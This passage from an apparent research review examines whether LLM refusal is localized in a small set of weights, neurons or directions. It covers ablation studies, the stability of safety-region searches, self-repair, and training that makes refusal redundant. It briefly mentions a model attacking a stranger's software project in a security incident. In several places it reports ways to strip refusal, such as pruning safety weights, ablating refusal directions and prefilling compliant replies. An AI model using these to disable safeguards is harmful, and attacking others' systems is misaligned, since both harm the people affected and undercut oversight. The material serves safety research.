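Adding a direction can change a model's moral judgements more than removing one. Pushing a 14B Qwen model along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of its judgements. A 23% reversal rate in Llama disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson used pushes of a standard size and compared them with pushes in random directions.

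Researchers could use the same approach to look for "value neurons". They might compare activations on texts that express opposing values, such as ambition and concern for others, and select the neurons that differ most. They could then amplify those neurons and test whether the model's answers to a values questionnaire shift. A shift would be causal evidence that the neurons influence how the model describes its values. But the neurons might control little beyond those answers, just as the 50 refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B mostly controlled wording.

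The models' self-reports did not match their behaviour in either the stock predictions or the security incident. Edited Gemma stated slightly lower confidence in its predictions, but when Fafuła asked for the same prediction five times, its answers were no more likely to change. Mythos 5 would have passed a short questionnaire on whether it is acceptable to attack a stranger's software project, despite its behaviour in the incident. A change to a few neurons would be evidence about values only if it shifted what the model does in several unrelated settings, such as how it advises a user with money troubles, whether it reports its own mistakes, and what it does when following a rule would prevent it from finishing a task.

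## Whether repeated searches find the same safety region

We can learn about a model's values from a safety region only if repeated searches find the same region. Most studies search with a single dataset, but if refusal has a definite place in the weights, a second team using different harmful prompts should find roughly the same place. Li and colleagues call this convergent identifiability, one of their three criteria for a safety region, along with reliability and locality.

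Li and colleagues tested this by repeating the searches of four published methods. Wei and colleagues' method selects single weights, using either SNIP or a simpler score called Wanda. SafeNeuron, from Zhao and colleagues, selects whole rows and columns of weight matrices. NLSR selects weights inside small add-on matrices, and SafeLayer selects a run of consecutive layers. For the first three methods, Li and colleagues ran each search on ten datasets, the one from the original study and nine new samples of the same size from a public collection of harmful questions. They then calculated the intersection over union (IoU), the number of components common to all ten regions divided by the number that appear in at least one. Identical regions would give an IoU of 1.

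| Method | IoU of ten regions | IoU after subtracting utility |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP (weights) | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda (weights) | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron (rows and columns) | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR (add-on matrices) | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover several cutoffs and models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The IoU of 0.01 comes from NLSR on a Mistral model, and every other IoU before subtraction was between 0.28 and 0.72. NLSR may be a special case because it trains new add-on matrices for each dataset, and two training runs can produce the same overall change with quite different numbers in those matrices.

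SafeLayer is missing from the table because Li and colleagues could not reproduce its results. Its first stage looks for the layers where a model's activations start to differ between harmful and harmless questions. This stage worked, finding about the same middle layers with all ten datasets. The second stage scales the weights in a run of layers up or down and counts how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so the researchers used GPT-4, whose judgments agreed closely with human labels. They still could not match the published counts for Llama 2. With two other sets of questions, the results no longer picked out a single run of layers, and refusals in Llama 2 peaked when the run ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29.

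### How much overlap chance would give

An IoU of 0.29 sounds like mostly disagreement, but chance would give far less. Suppose ten people each pick 1% of a model's weights at random. The probability that a given weight is in all ten selections is $0.01^{10}$, and the probability that it is in at least one is $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 0.096. The expected IoU is therefore about

$$\frac{0.01^{10}}{1-0.99^{10}}\approx\frac{10^{-20}}{0.096}\approx 10^{-19}$$

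In a model with seven billion weights, the ten people would almost certainly have no weight in common. When Li and colleagues took the top 1% of weights by SNIP score in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the IoU was 0.29. Since all ten selections were the same size, between 31% and 80% of each one must have appeared in all the others, which is at least 20 million weights. (The figure would be 31% if every remaining weight appeared in nine of the ten selections, and 80% if every remaining weight appeared in only one.)

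An IoU across ten sets is also a strict measure, because a weight that one search misses counts as a disagreement even if the other nine found it. Suppose a model has a fixed safety region, and each search finds a random 90% of it and nothing else. Any two searches would have an IoU of about 0.82, but all ten would share only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the region. The SNIP results are therefore compatible with a real region and fairly accurate searches.

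The overlap depended on which datasets were compared. Li and colleagues applied the neuron method to an 8B Llama 3 model, adding the datasets one at a time and measuring the overlap after subtracting utility neurons. Adding one of the nine new samples last reduced the overlap by 3.3%. When they reversed the order, adding the original study's dataset last reduced it by 23.7%. The nine new samples came from the same source and were nearly identical in average meaning, while the original dataset differed slightly. The experiment in effect compared two sources of prompts, not ten, and a more varied collection would probably have given less overlap.

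The researchers also built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or human trafficking. With SNIP and Wanda, datasets that were closer in meaning tended to give regions that overlapped more, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. But these tests used only five categories, or ten pairs, and the SNIP correlations in the 7B model were weak enough that they could be due to chance. For the neuron method, which they tested on twelve categories, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

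Searches that use different harmful prompts find regions that only partly overlap. The overlap is smaller than it should be if refusal were a compact module, but it still includes millions of weights, which would not happen if the regions were only products of the dataset.

### Whether the shared weights are about safety

The agreement could have a dull explanation, which is that some weights score highly on any text. This is easiest to see with Wanda. The score for the weight in row i and column j is

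$$I(W_{ij})=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ measures the size of the activations that reach the weight while the model processes the responses in the dataset. Only the second factor depends on the dataset. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and another in the same row is 0.01. The smaller weight needs activations fifty times as large to get the same score, so the larger one will usually rank higher whether the responses are refusals or recipes. SNIP also multiplies by the size of the weight, but its other factor is the slope of the loss, which depends more on what the model is writing. This may be why the Wanda regions overlapped so much more than the SNIP regions.

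Subtracting the utility region gives a rough test. Li and colleagues ran each search on a dataset of ordinary instructions to find this region, then removed its components from all ten safety regions. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the intersection over union (IoU) fell from 0.29 to 0.18 for SNIP (the top 1% for safety minus the top 2% for utility) and from 0.62 to 0.16 for neurons.

The fall tells us something about what the searches had in common. Imagine that the ten neuron regions contain 100 different neurons between them, of which 62 are in every region. Subtraction can lower the IoU only if it removes a larger share of those 62 than of the other 38. Even if it removed none of the 38, it would have to remove 55 of the 62 to bring the IoU down to 0.16, since that leaves 7 shared neurons out of 45. In general, if the IoU is r before subtraction and r′ after it, the share of the common core that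 also belongs to the utility region is at least

$$\frac{r-r'}{r\,(1-r')}$$

This comes to about 88% for the neurons, 72% for Wanda at the same cutoffs as SNIP, and 46% for SNIP. So most of the overlap among the neuron searches, and among the Wanda searches, was also important for ordinary text. That would help explain why removing the top safety weights without subtraction left Llama 2 barely able to answer questions.

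Some of the agreement seems specific to safety, or at least to refusing. After the researchers subtracted the top 9% of utility weights, the SNIP regions still had an IoU of 0.17, far more than chance. All ten SNIP datasets paired harmful questions with refusals, so weights that help produce a refusal are an obvious candidate for the remaining overlap.

Refusal may still have a stable location despite the low overlap after subtraction. Subtraction tends to remove the components with the highest scores, because those usually score highly for everything. The remaining components are more often close to the cutoff, where a slightly different sample of prompts can move them in or out of the region. Li and colleagues also used only one utility dataset. They did not test whether ten searches with ten collections of cooking questions, for example, would agree any better, so we don't know whether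 safety regions are unusually unstable.

Other work suggests that repeated searches can find different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can substantially change the circuit found for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports several different circuits that each reproduce a network's behaviour perfectly, though only in small networks trained on toy tasks.

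### What subtraction leaves out

Subtraction keeps an ablation from stopping refusals just by ruining the model's writing. But it also excludes everything that safety shares with general competence, so a small remainder can't show that the whole safety region is small.

Suppose refusing a request uses 1,000 weights in one model and 50,000 in another, and all but 100 in each model also help with ordinary questions. A researcher who subtracts the shared weights is left with 100 in both models. Removing those 100 may break refusal in both, and the researcher may report a tiny safety region each time, even though refusal in the second model uses fifty times as many weights.

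The top safety and utility weights overlap substantially. When Wei and colleagues subtracted the top 1% of utility weights from the top 1% of safety weights in the 7B model, 0.63% of the model's weights remained, so the two groups shared 37% of their weights, compared with about 1% for unrelated rankings. When they subtracted the top 9% for utility from the top 8% for safety, 2.99% remained, so they had discarded 63% of the top safety weights. Safety and utility overlapped more in the attention modules than in the MLPs, so subtraction discards a larger share of the top safety weights in attention and can make refusal look more concentrated in the MLPs than it is.

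Wei and colleagues said they were looking only for the part of the weights specific to safety. Readers are mistaken when they treat the size of that part as the size of everything in the weights that safety depends on.

### Why 3% is a budget

The familiar percentage also depends on a search over cutoffs. Wei and colleagues tried values from 0.1% to 90% for both the safety and the utility cutoff, and reported the combinations that worked best while removing less than 3% of the weights. Here are some of their results for the 7B model:

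| Safety cutoff | Utility cutoff | Weights removed | Attack success in normal use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.63% | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 4% | 4% | 2.03% | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| 5% | 6% | 2.10% | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 5% | 2.41% | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 8% | 9% | 2.99% | 0.87 | 0.52 |

Removing 2.99% of the weights broke slightly fewer refusals than removing 2.41%, so these numbers don't mark the edge of a natural unit. The right size for the region depends on how many refusals a researcher wants to break and how much accuracy they are willing to lose. Removing 3% of the weights is enough to break refusal if they are chosen well, but a better search might find a smaller set that is also enough. Neither 3% nor that smaller number would measure how many weights the intact model uses when it refuses.

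### Directions that help both useful and harmful training

Ponkshe and colleagues approached the same problem by subtracting the base model's weights from the aligned model's, rather than by using importance scores. This gave them the main directions in which alignment had moved the weights. If these directions are specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should interact with them differently than useful fine-tuning does.

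To test this, they fine-tuned aligned models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful question-answer pairs. They then kept only the part of each update that lay along the main alignment directions, and compared the results with those for the same number of random directions. The mathematics and harmful updates lay along the alignment directions to the same extent, and no more than along random ones. But for both kinds of training, the part along the alignment directions tended to have more effect than the part along random ones.

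The alignment directions sometimes had little more effect on harmfulness than random ones. In a Llama model with one billion weights, harmful fine-tuning raised a harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 2.80 to 4.07. Keeping three quarters of the directions gave 3.66 for the alignment directions and 3.55 and 3.56 for two kinds of random direction. In a small Qwen model, the alignment directions gave 1.90 and the random ones 1.92 and 1.83. These results are better evidence that the alignment directions aren't specific to safety than that they are especially powerful.

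In another experiment, the researchers trained on a mixture of one-fifth harmful examples and four-fifths mathematics. They then tried to reduce the harm by removing the part of the update that lay along the alignment directions, but harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and damaged mathematical ability less. The researchers also found no safety-specific directions when they used models trained only for safety, so the result doesn't depend on general alignment training having mixed safety with helpfulness.

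They also compared the updates with one another and found the strongest overlap between useful and harmful fine-tuning. If safety had a dedicated subspace, alignment and harmful fine-tuning should overlap, since harmful fine-tuning removes the safety that alignment adds. However, both fine-tuning updates started from the same aligned model and came from similar training, which could make them resemble each other whatever the data contained.

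Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is "highly entangled" with general learning. This seems right for the directions that dominate training. A narrow exception could still exist, because one direction among thousands adds very little to an overlap between large subspaces. The refusal direction is such an exception in the activations, and some models have several independent refusal directions. Entanglement also doesn't make safety hard to remove. It may even make removal easier if harmful training can use the same effective directions as useful training.

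### Different regions as separate points of failure

Defenders of localization can accept all of this and reply that the regions don't need to match. If removing a region breaks refusal, that region is a point of failure, even if another search finds a different one. Li and colleagues compared which components the searches selected, but they did not remove a region found with one dataset and test the model on another kind of harm. Two regions could share few weights and still have the same effect.

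Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, provide an example. Instead of scoring components one at a time, they trained an on-off switch for every component and rewarded solutions that broke refusal while removing as little as possible. In the same Llama-3.1-8B model, they found three regions by changing the type of component they searched for:

| What the search could remove | Amount removed | Attack success |
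|---|---|---|
| Neurons only | 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% |
| Attention heads and neurons | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% |
| Attention heads only | 8.89% of heads | 60.2% |

The first two regions differ in size and kind, but ablating either one breaks refusal almost completely, as measured by a model that classifies whether responses are harmful. The researchers found the regions using only 100 examples from one dataset, yet the effect generalized to a separate benchmark of harmful agentic tasks, where attack success was 96.6% for the first region and 81.5% for the second. Each ablation also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 5.5 percentage points, although Yu and colleagues describe safety circuits as separate from the ones behind general ability.

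Other defenders dispute the instability itself. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts and selected the neurons that contributed most to recognizing harm. Across ten models, the neurons they found with two different harmful datasets had an average IoU of 0.90. When they changed only the probe's random seed, the average was 0.77. They attribute the differences between seeds mainly to neurons near the cutoff and to redundant neurons.

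These numbers look much better than those of Li and colleagues, but each measures the overlap between only two sets. If each search finds a random share of a fixed region, an IoU of 0.90 for two searches corresponds to about 0.59 for ten, and 0.77 corresponds to about 0.25. Both are close to the range in the ten-dataset experiment. The two searches also used the same harmless prompts, which were academic reasoning questions, so some of the neurons may respond to the difference between academic and everyday language. And a neuron that helps a probe recognize harm isn't necessarily required for the model to refuse.

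A search can be designed to find a more stable region. *NeuronFuzz* (2026), a method for testing model safety, repeats its search on resampled data and keeps only the neurons it selects consistently. This reduces the effect of noise from small samples, but if all the samples come from one dataset, a different dataset may still produce a different region.

The reply about points of failure defends the ablation results well, but it weakens the argument that small regions show safety to be a thin layer. If ablating any one of several regions can break refusal, the size of one region doesn't measure how thick the layer is. An attacker needs to find only one of these regions, while a developer who wants to preserve refusal by freezing weights during fine-tuning has to protect them all. Studies that tried freezing have reached opposite conclusions about whether it works.

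## How redundancy and self-repair affect ablation results

An ablation score doesn't necessarily show how much a component contributes to a behavior. If removing some neurons eliminates 90% of a model's refusals, those neurons may not have produced 90% of them. Two small examples show why.

Suppose a behaviour takes ten steps, each performed by a different component that needs the output of the one before. Removing any one component stops the behaviour completely. The same would happen with three steps or three hundred, so the result doesn't show how many steps there are. Now suppose instead that two components can each produce the behaviour alone. Removing only one has no effect, but removing both stops the behaviour completely.

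The table compares these cases with one in which ten components each add a tenth of the total.

| Arrangement | Loss from removing one component | Sum of all the single losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps in a chain | 100% | 1,000% |
| Two parallel routes | 0% | 0% |
| Ten equal contributions | 10% | 100% |

The loss from removing a component equals that component's contribution only when the contributions are additive. Real networks mix all three arrangements. If three steps of the ten-step chain each had a backup, a researcher who removed components one at a time would find the seven components without backups and miss the six that carry out the other three steps.

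Importance scores such as SNIP have the same weakness because they consider one weight at a time. If a second route already performs the same function as a weight, zeroing that weight hardly changes the loss, so it ranks low. A search based on such scores will therefore tend to find the parts of refusal that have no backup.

### Self-repair

In the example of parallel routes, both routes work all the time. A component might also contribute more when another is missing, which researchers call self-repair.

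In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a seven-billion-weight language model. They gave the model the beginnings of factual statements, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. One was the layer's direct effect, or how much its own output raised the logit of the model's preferred answer. The other was how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

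Ablating a layer should lower the preferred answer's score by at least the layer's direct effect, since it removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that use it. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller. In one example, ablating the attention module in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute more. Several later MLPs had been lowering the preferred answer's score, and they lowered it less after the ablation. This compensation, called the Hydra effect, was only partial. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the backups.

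Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in individual attention heads, across several model families and on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair was larger than the original effect, so the model predicted better without the head.

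Some self-repair happens without backup components. Before a model computes its final logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which enlarges what is left, including other components' support for the same answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this accounts for 30% of self-repair.

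Another mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. If a researcher removes the early component, the later one has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. By the formula above, the network has repaired 0.7x of the damage, although no other component has taken over the early component's role.

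Rushing and Nanda came to suspect that many cases of self-repair might be side effects of putting a model into a state that no ordinary input would produce, though they had at first assumed that self-repair served a purpose. They also thought it was too noisy to have a single explanation.

### Compensation as a standing opposition

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair does have a mechanism, and that it resembles anti-erasure. On this account, the components that seem to compensate for an ablated component were already opposing it in the intact model, and the ablation just releases this opposition.

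Ahmad and colleagues gave four chat models pairs of true and false statements to classify, where the statements in each pair differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set the core's activation to a series of values, described by a dose λ, rather than simply deleting the core. At λ = 1, the core has its normal activation, and at λ = −1, it has the activation it would have on the opposite statement. At λ = 0, its activation is halfway between the two, so it carries no information about which answer is right.

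At each dose, they measured how much some other component contributed to the margin, the gap between the average logits of the right answer words and the wrong ones. They found that the contribution E followed a nearly straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

"Own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which pushes against the core's signal. For one neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B, the fitted values were −0.195 for "own" and −0.653 for γ. This gives

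$$E(1)\approx-0.85\qquad E(0)\approx-0.20\qquad E(-1)\approx+0.46$$

The neuron lowers the margin by 0.85 when the core is intact and by 0.20 when the core is neutralized, so it works against the right answer in both cases. Someone who looked only at the improvement of 0.65 might conclude that the neuron had started to support the right answer. It does that only once the core's signal is partly reversed, at a dose of about −0.3.

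A true backup's contribution should stay flat while the core's signal is strong enough and rise only when the signal gets too weak, so a straight-line response suggests that a component is not a true backup. To test the line, Ahmad and colleagues fitted it using doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the results at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was about 9% of the range over which the component's contribution varied. Of the 81 components they tested that could respond to the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The same responses appeared in the base versions of the models, so post-training did not create them.

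This is good evidence that many apparent backups are not backups, but it doesn't cover every case. In the simplest version of the fit, the line accounts for over 95% of the variation for some components and under 20% for others. A gentle curve might also have passed the test at the two intermediate doses. The experiments covered only one task, judging factual statements with a one-word answer, so they don't show whether refusal has counterweights of this kind.

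Measuring activations as doses also shows a problem with ablations that set them to zero. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. For the true statement, 5 is a dose of 1 and 3 is a dose of −1, so zero is a dose of −4, which signals "false" much more strongly than any real statement would. For the false statement, the scale is reversed, so zero is a dose of +4, which exaggerates the correct signal. Setting the neuron to zero therefore reverses the signal for the true statement and strengthens it for the false one, instead of removing it. Many safety studies also set neurons or weights to zero, so they may be doing something other than removing a signal.

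### Dormant features and independent directions

Some studies have looked for redundancy in refusal itself. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each harmful prompt, they searched for a set of features whose removal made the model comply, according to a harmful-content classifier.

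Of the features the researchers found, 77 of 110 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma-2-2B were inactive on the prompts in question. Removing these features still mattered, even though removing an inactive feature should make no difference. Removing the full sets worked on about 600 of 861 harmful prompts in Llama and about 280 in Gemma, but when the researchers left the inactive features in place, it worked on only 372 and 103. They conclude that removing the active features activated some of the inactive ones, which then kept the model refusing.

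The role of the dormant features is less clear. In Llama, about three quarters of them became active after the ablation, nearly always on the marker that opens every text. A token in these models can draw only on the tokens before it, so activity on the first marker can't reflect what the user asked. This activity looks more like a general disturbance from the ablation than a second detector of harm. In Gemma, the features became active on a wider range of tokens and were more clearly linked to refusal. When the researchers forced them on and asked about the benefits of meditation, the model called meditation harmful, and at higher settings it refused to answer.

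Prakash and colleagues also found what looks like a chain of features in Llama. Removing a further set of features alone broke refusal on 330 of the 372 prompts. It also switched off 12% of the active features in the original set and weakened the rest by 81%, so the two sets seem to depend on each other. Either set would have looked like the full set of refusal features to someone who found only that one. In Gemma, removing the further set alone almost never broke refusal. These details may not hold up well, since sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

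There is also more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions that suppress refusal when removed and cause it when added. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found groups of up to five perpendicular directions that still controlled refusal when combined in any positive proportions.

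Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers may turn a change along one into a change along another. In one study, removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. The researchers therefore set a stricter standard, under which two directions are independent only if removing either one leaves the other's strength unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly met this standard, and removing any one of them broke refusal much more often than removing a random direction.

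When several of these directions were removed at once from Gemma-2-2B, attack success rose with each additional direction, though by less each time. With four or more removed, it was higher than after removing the usual refusal direction. Each direction therefore seems to supply part of what makes the model refuse. If they were fully parallel routes to refusal, removing one would have done nothing, and if they were links in a strict chain, removing one would have been enough. However, all the directions came from a search with the same target responses, so they may be less distinct than they appear, and there may be others that the search could not find.

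The choice of direction also affects how well the model does on other tasks. Removing the usual refusal direction from Qwen2.5-14B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 70.8 to 63.3. Removing the direction Wollschläger and colleagues found lowered it only to 67.9. So when a model gets worse at something after losing its refusals, part of the decline may come from the researcher's choice of direction.

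### Several contributors and one point of failure

Removing one direction is often enough to stop refusal, even if refusal has several independent directions. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that removing the usual direction raised attack success to between 60% and 92% in four chat models. They conclude that whatever redundancy these models have "is therefore not functional".

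A threshold would explain both findings. Suppose five directions each add 1 to a refusal signal, and the model refuses only if the total is more than 4. On a harmful request the total is 5, so the model refuses. Removing any one direction lowers the total to 4, so the model complies, even though 80% of the signal remains. If some requests produce a stronger signal than others, removing a second and a third direction will make the model comply with a few more of them, much as happened in Gemma.

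A refusal score records only whether the model refused, so it can't show how much of the signal is left. After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the Llama 2 models, the default system prompt brought back many refusals, which suggests that something can remain.

### Toxicity reduction across many neurons

Besides using ablation, researchers can estimate how much of a network takes part in a behaviour by copying activations from a trained model into its earlier version, as Chen and colleagues did in studying safety neurons.

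Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied four models that they had trained by direct preference optimization to write less toxic text. Lee and colleagues had earlier attributed the effect of such training to a few "toxic neurons", which became less active. In each original model, Yang and colleagues set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their post-training activations. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, but changing the 256 neurons lowered it only to 0.488.

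The rest of the effect came from small shifts in activation across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half the neurons moved the model away from toxicity and the others moved it towards it, leaving a modest net reduction in each layer. When Yang and colleagues copied the activations of all the neurons that had moved the model away from toxicity, they reproduced about 85% of the training effect in Llama and exceeded the full effect in two other models.

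This training was superficial in that it barely changed the directions of the MLP neurons' output vectors, but the change wasn't confined to a small region. Subtracting a single toxicity direction from the last layer of the original Llama model still achieved over 60% of the reduction in toxicity, though with some loss of text quality. A change spread over the whole network can therefore be easy to imitate, and presumably to cancel, along one direction.

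The study concerns toxic continuations of text, and refusal may work differently. Chen and colleagues traced most of the effect of their safety training to a few percent of the MLP neurons, but that training did not change the pretrained weights. Preference training that can change every weight may spread its effects more widely.

### Which way the errors run

Redundancy and self-repair mostly make ablation understate a component's role. When other components make up for part of the loss, or stop counteracting the removed component, the behaviour changes less than it otherwise would. So when ablation does break refusal, it does so despite any compensation, and self-repair can't explain the result. This makes the ablation studies solid evidence that refusal is fragile, which is the first of the four things people mean by "shallow".

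Ablations that disable refusal are weak evidence that refusal depends on few parameters. The removed part may be one of many steps that refusal requires, or one of several contributors to a signal that was only just strong enough. The ablation may also have missed components with backups, because removing one of them alone has little effect. In each case, the region researchers report is smaller than the mechanism, sometimes by an unknown factor.

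Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial self-repair will rarely hide the most important ones. Ablation is still less helpful for estimating the size of a mechanism than for finding out whether a component matters at all, because the small contributions it misses can add up to most of the effect, as they did in the toxicity study.

Null results from ablation need the most caution. When Reblitz-Richardson removed a moral judgement direction from one layer of OLMo, the model's verdicts were about as accurate as before. The direction may play no part in those verdicts, or the model may have other ways to reach them. Searches for a model's values will often produce null results like this. Redundancy could also explain why freezing the critical weights in Llama 2 did so little to preserve refusal during fine-tuning.

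Ablation can also overstate a component's role, because removing it can put the model into an unusual state in which it loses behaviours the component had little to do with. Controls help detect this error, and most of the safety studies include them. When Prakash and colleagues removed matching numbers of random active features, they broke refusal on no prompts in Llama and on five in Gemma.

Zhao and colleagues installed refusal in a base model by training only its safety neurons. This result is important for the thin-layer view, and because it doesn't depend on ablation, self-repair is not an objection to it.

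### Training models to refuse in several ways

If refusal has a single point of failure because ordinary training never discouraged one, developers could train against it. Coalson and Hong did this in ten rounds. In each round, they found a direction whose removal stopped the model from refusing, then trained the model to refuse without that direction or any earlier ones.

In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions from the finished model raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison version, each round of training removed only the latest direction, so the model could go on relying on the earlier ones. Removing that version's ten directions raised attack success to 97%. Both versions had several directions that could cause refusal when added, but only the first version still refused reliably after they were removed.

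The training also lowered the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak prompt on five models to 1.6%, compared with averages of 11% to 48% for the original models. But the ten directions aren't ten separate mechanisms. The last five were hardly active on any prompt, and Coalson and Hong suspect that by then the model was refusing in ways that no single direction captures. A new search in the trained Llama model also found a direction whose removal raised attack success to 17%, compared with 93% for the original model.

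Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, applied a similar idea to neurons. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly identified the 5% of neurons in each layer that best predicted whether a request was harmful, switched them off, and trained the model to refuse anyway. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the success rate from 0.89 to 0.04 for an attack that prunes safety neurons. Accuracy on the fine-tuning task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, was 0.92, compared with 0.93 without the defence.

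Gao and colleagues' attack worked better when they kept updating their list of neurons. When they kept the list fixed, the attack succeeded only 29% of the time. Refusal had evidently moved to other neurons during training. This is another reason published safety regions overlap so little, since a region may describe a model only at one point in its training.

### Whether more redundancy would mean deeper values

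These models are harder to break, so their alignment would look deeper on the usual ablation tests, but that doesn't show that they have deeper values. Gao and colleagues trained every route towards the same target, a fixed sentence of apology and refusal. Such training can make the refusal harder to remove without changing the model's values.

Redundancy also doesn't require a large change to the model. Coalson and Hong got similar results when they left the original weights alone and trained low-rank additions amounting to about 5% of the model's parameters. Their training data included 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. If a small safety region is weak evidence that alignment is shallow, a large one is also weak evidence that it is deep, because developers can produce one with so little training.

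The trained models' behaviour partly supports this. The Llama-3-8B model that could lose ten refusal directions and still refuse gave harmful answers to at least 83% of harmful requests when the researchers supplied the first few words of a compliant reply. Its refusals were redundant across directions but still depended heavily on how the response began. The trained Gemma and Qwen models resisted this attack well. Some models also became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming, although a better grasp of why some requests are harmful should have made them better at it. Gemma-2-9B answered all 50 of the harmless requests in one test before the training and 76% of them afterwards.

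A better argument for linking redundancy to values is that real values would probably produce redundancy. Someone asked to help poison a neighbour's dog could refuse because it is cruel to the dog, because it would hurt the neighbour, and because it is a crime. A person who stopped caring about the law would still have the other two reasons. If a model's refusals similarly rested on different considerations, removing one should leave the others in place, and we might find several independent directions.

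But we would also find several directions if training had taught the model to produce the same apology in several ways. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know what each direction responds to and whether it affects responses other than refusals. For example, a direction that represented concern for animals should affect the advice a model gives about keeping a dog in a small flat. Neither training study ran a test like this.

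A lack of redundancy is also weak evidence that values are missing. A model might weigh cruelty, the neighbour's feelings and the law separately, then pass the result through a single direction just before it writes its first word. Removing that direction would make the model help with the poisoning, even though all the earlier weighing still took place.

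## How localized other abilities are

The argument that alignment is shallow because safety depends on few weights assumes that such small regions are unusual. If a model's mathematical ability depended on an equally small region, size would be poor evidence of shallowness, since few people would call that ability shallow. Researchers have searched for the parts of models behind mathematics, coding and several other abilities, and the parts they find are often at least as small as the safety regions.

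### Mathematics and coding

The closest counterpart to the Llama 2 pruning study is *Math Neurosurgery*, by Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024). They used Wanda to score weights on school mathematics problems and again on a test of reading comprehension or general knowledge. Then, using the same kind of subtraction as Wei and colleagues, they selected the weights that ranked near the top only for mathematics. In a Llama 3.2 model with one billion weights, these made up 1.5% to 1.8% of the total, compared with the 3% usually quoted for safety. Setting them to zero removed nearly all of the model's ability to solve the problems, while scores on the other tests fell about as much as after random deletions. Results were similar in the other four models, which had up to eight billion weights, and the damage extended to mathematics datasets not used in the search.

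As with safety, the percentage does not measure everything the ability uses. Christ and colleagues tried cutoffs from 0.01% to 15% and reported the best, which was 15% for this model. The subtraction therefore discarded more than four fifths of the top mathematics weights, because they were also top weights for the other test.

The mathematics region may be more stable than the safety region. With at least 100 problems per sample, regions from two random samples overlapped by about 95%. If each search finds a random 95% of a fixed region, ten searches would have an IoU of about 0.6. Li and colleagues found an IoU of 0.25 to 0.37 for safety, using the same score and a similar subtraction. However, they used prompts from two sources, while the mathematics samples all came from one dataset.

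Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, searched for attention heads instead. They ran each model a few hundred times at most, with a different random set of heads switched off each time, and fitted the equation

$$y \approx \beta_0 + \Phi x$$

In this equation, y lists the model's accuracy in each run, Φ records which heads were off, and x is the estimated effect of switching off each head. The fitting procedure favors solutions in which most of these effects are zero, so the search assumes that few heads matter. The real test was switching off the top five heads together afterwards. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points.

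| Model | Total heads | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | −22.8 | −6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | −40.8 | −10.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | −40.6 | −11.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 512 | −31.7 | −49.0 |
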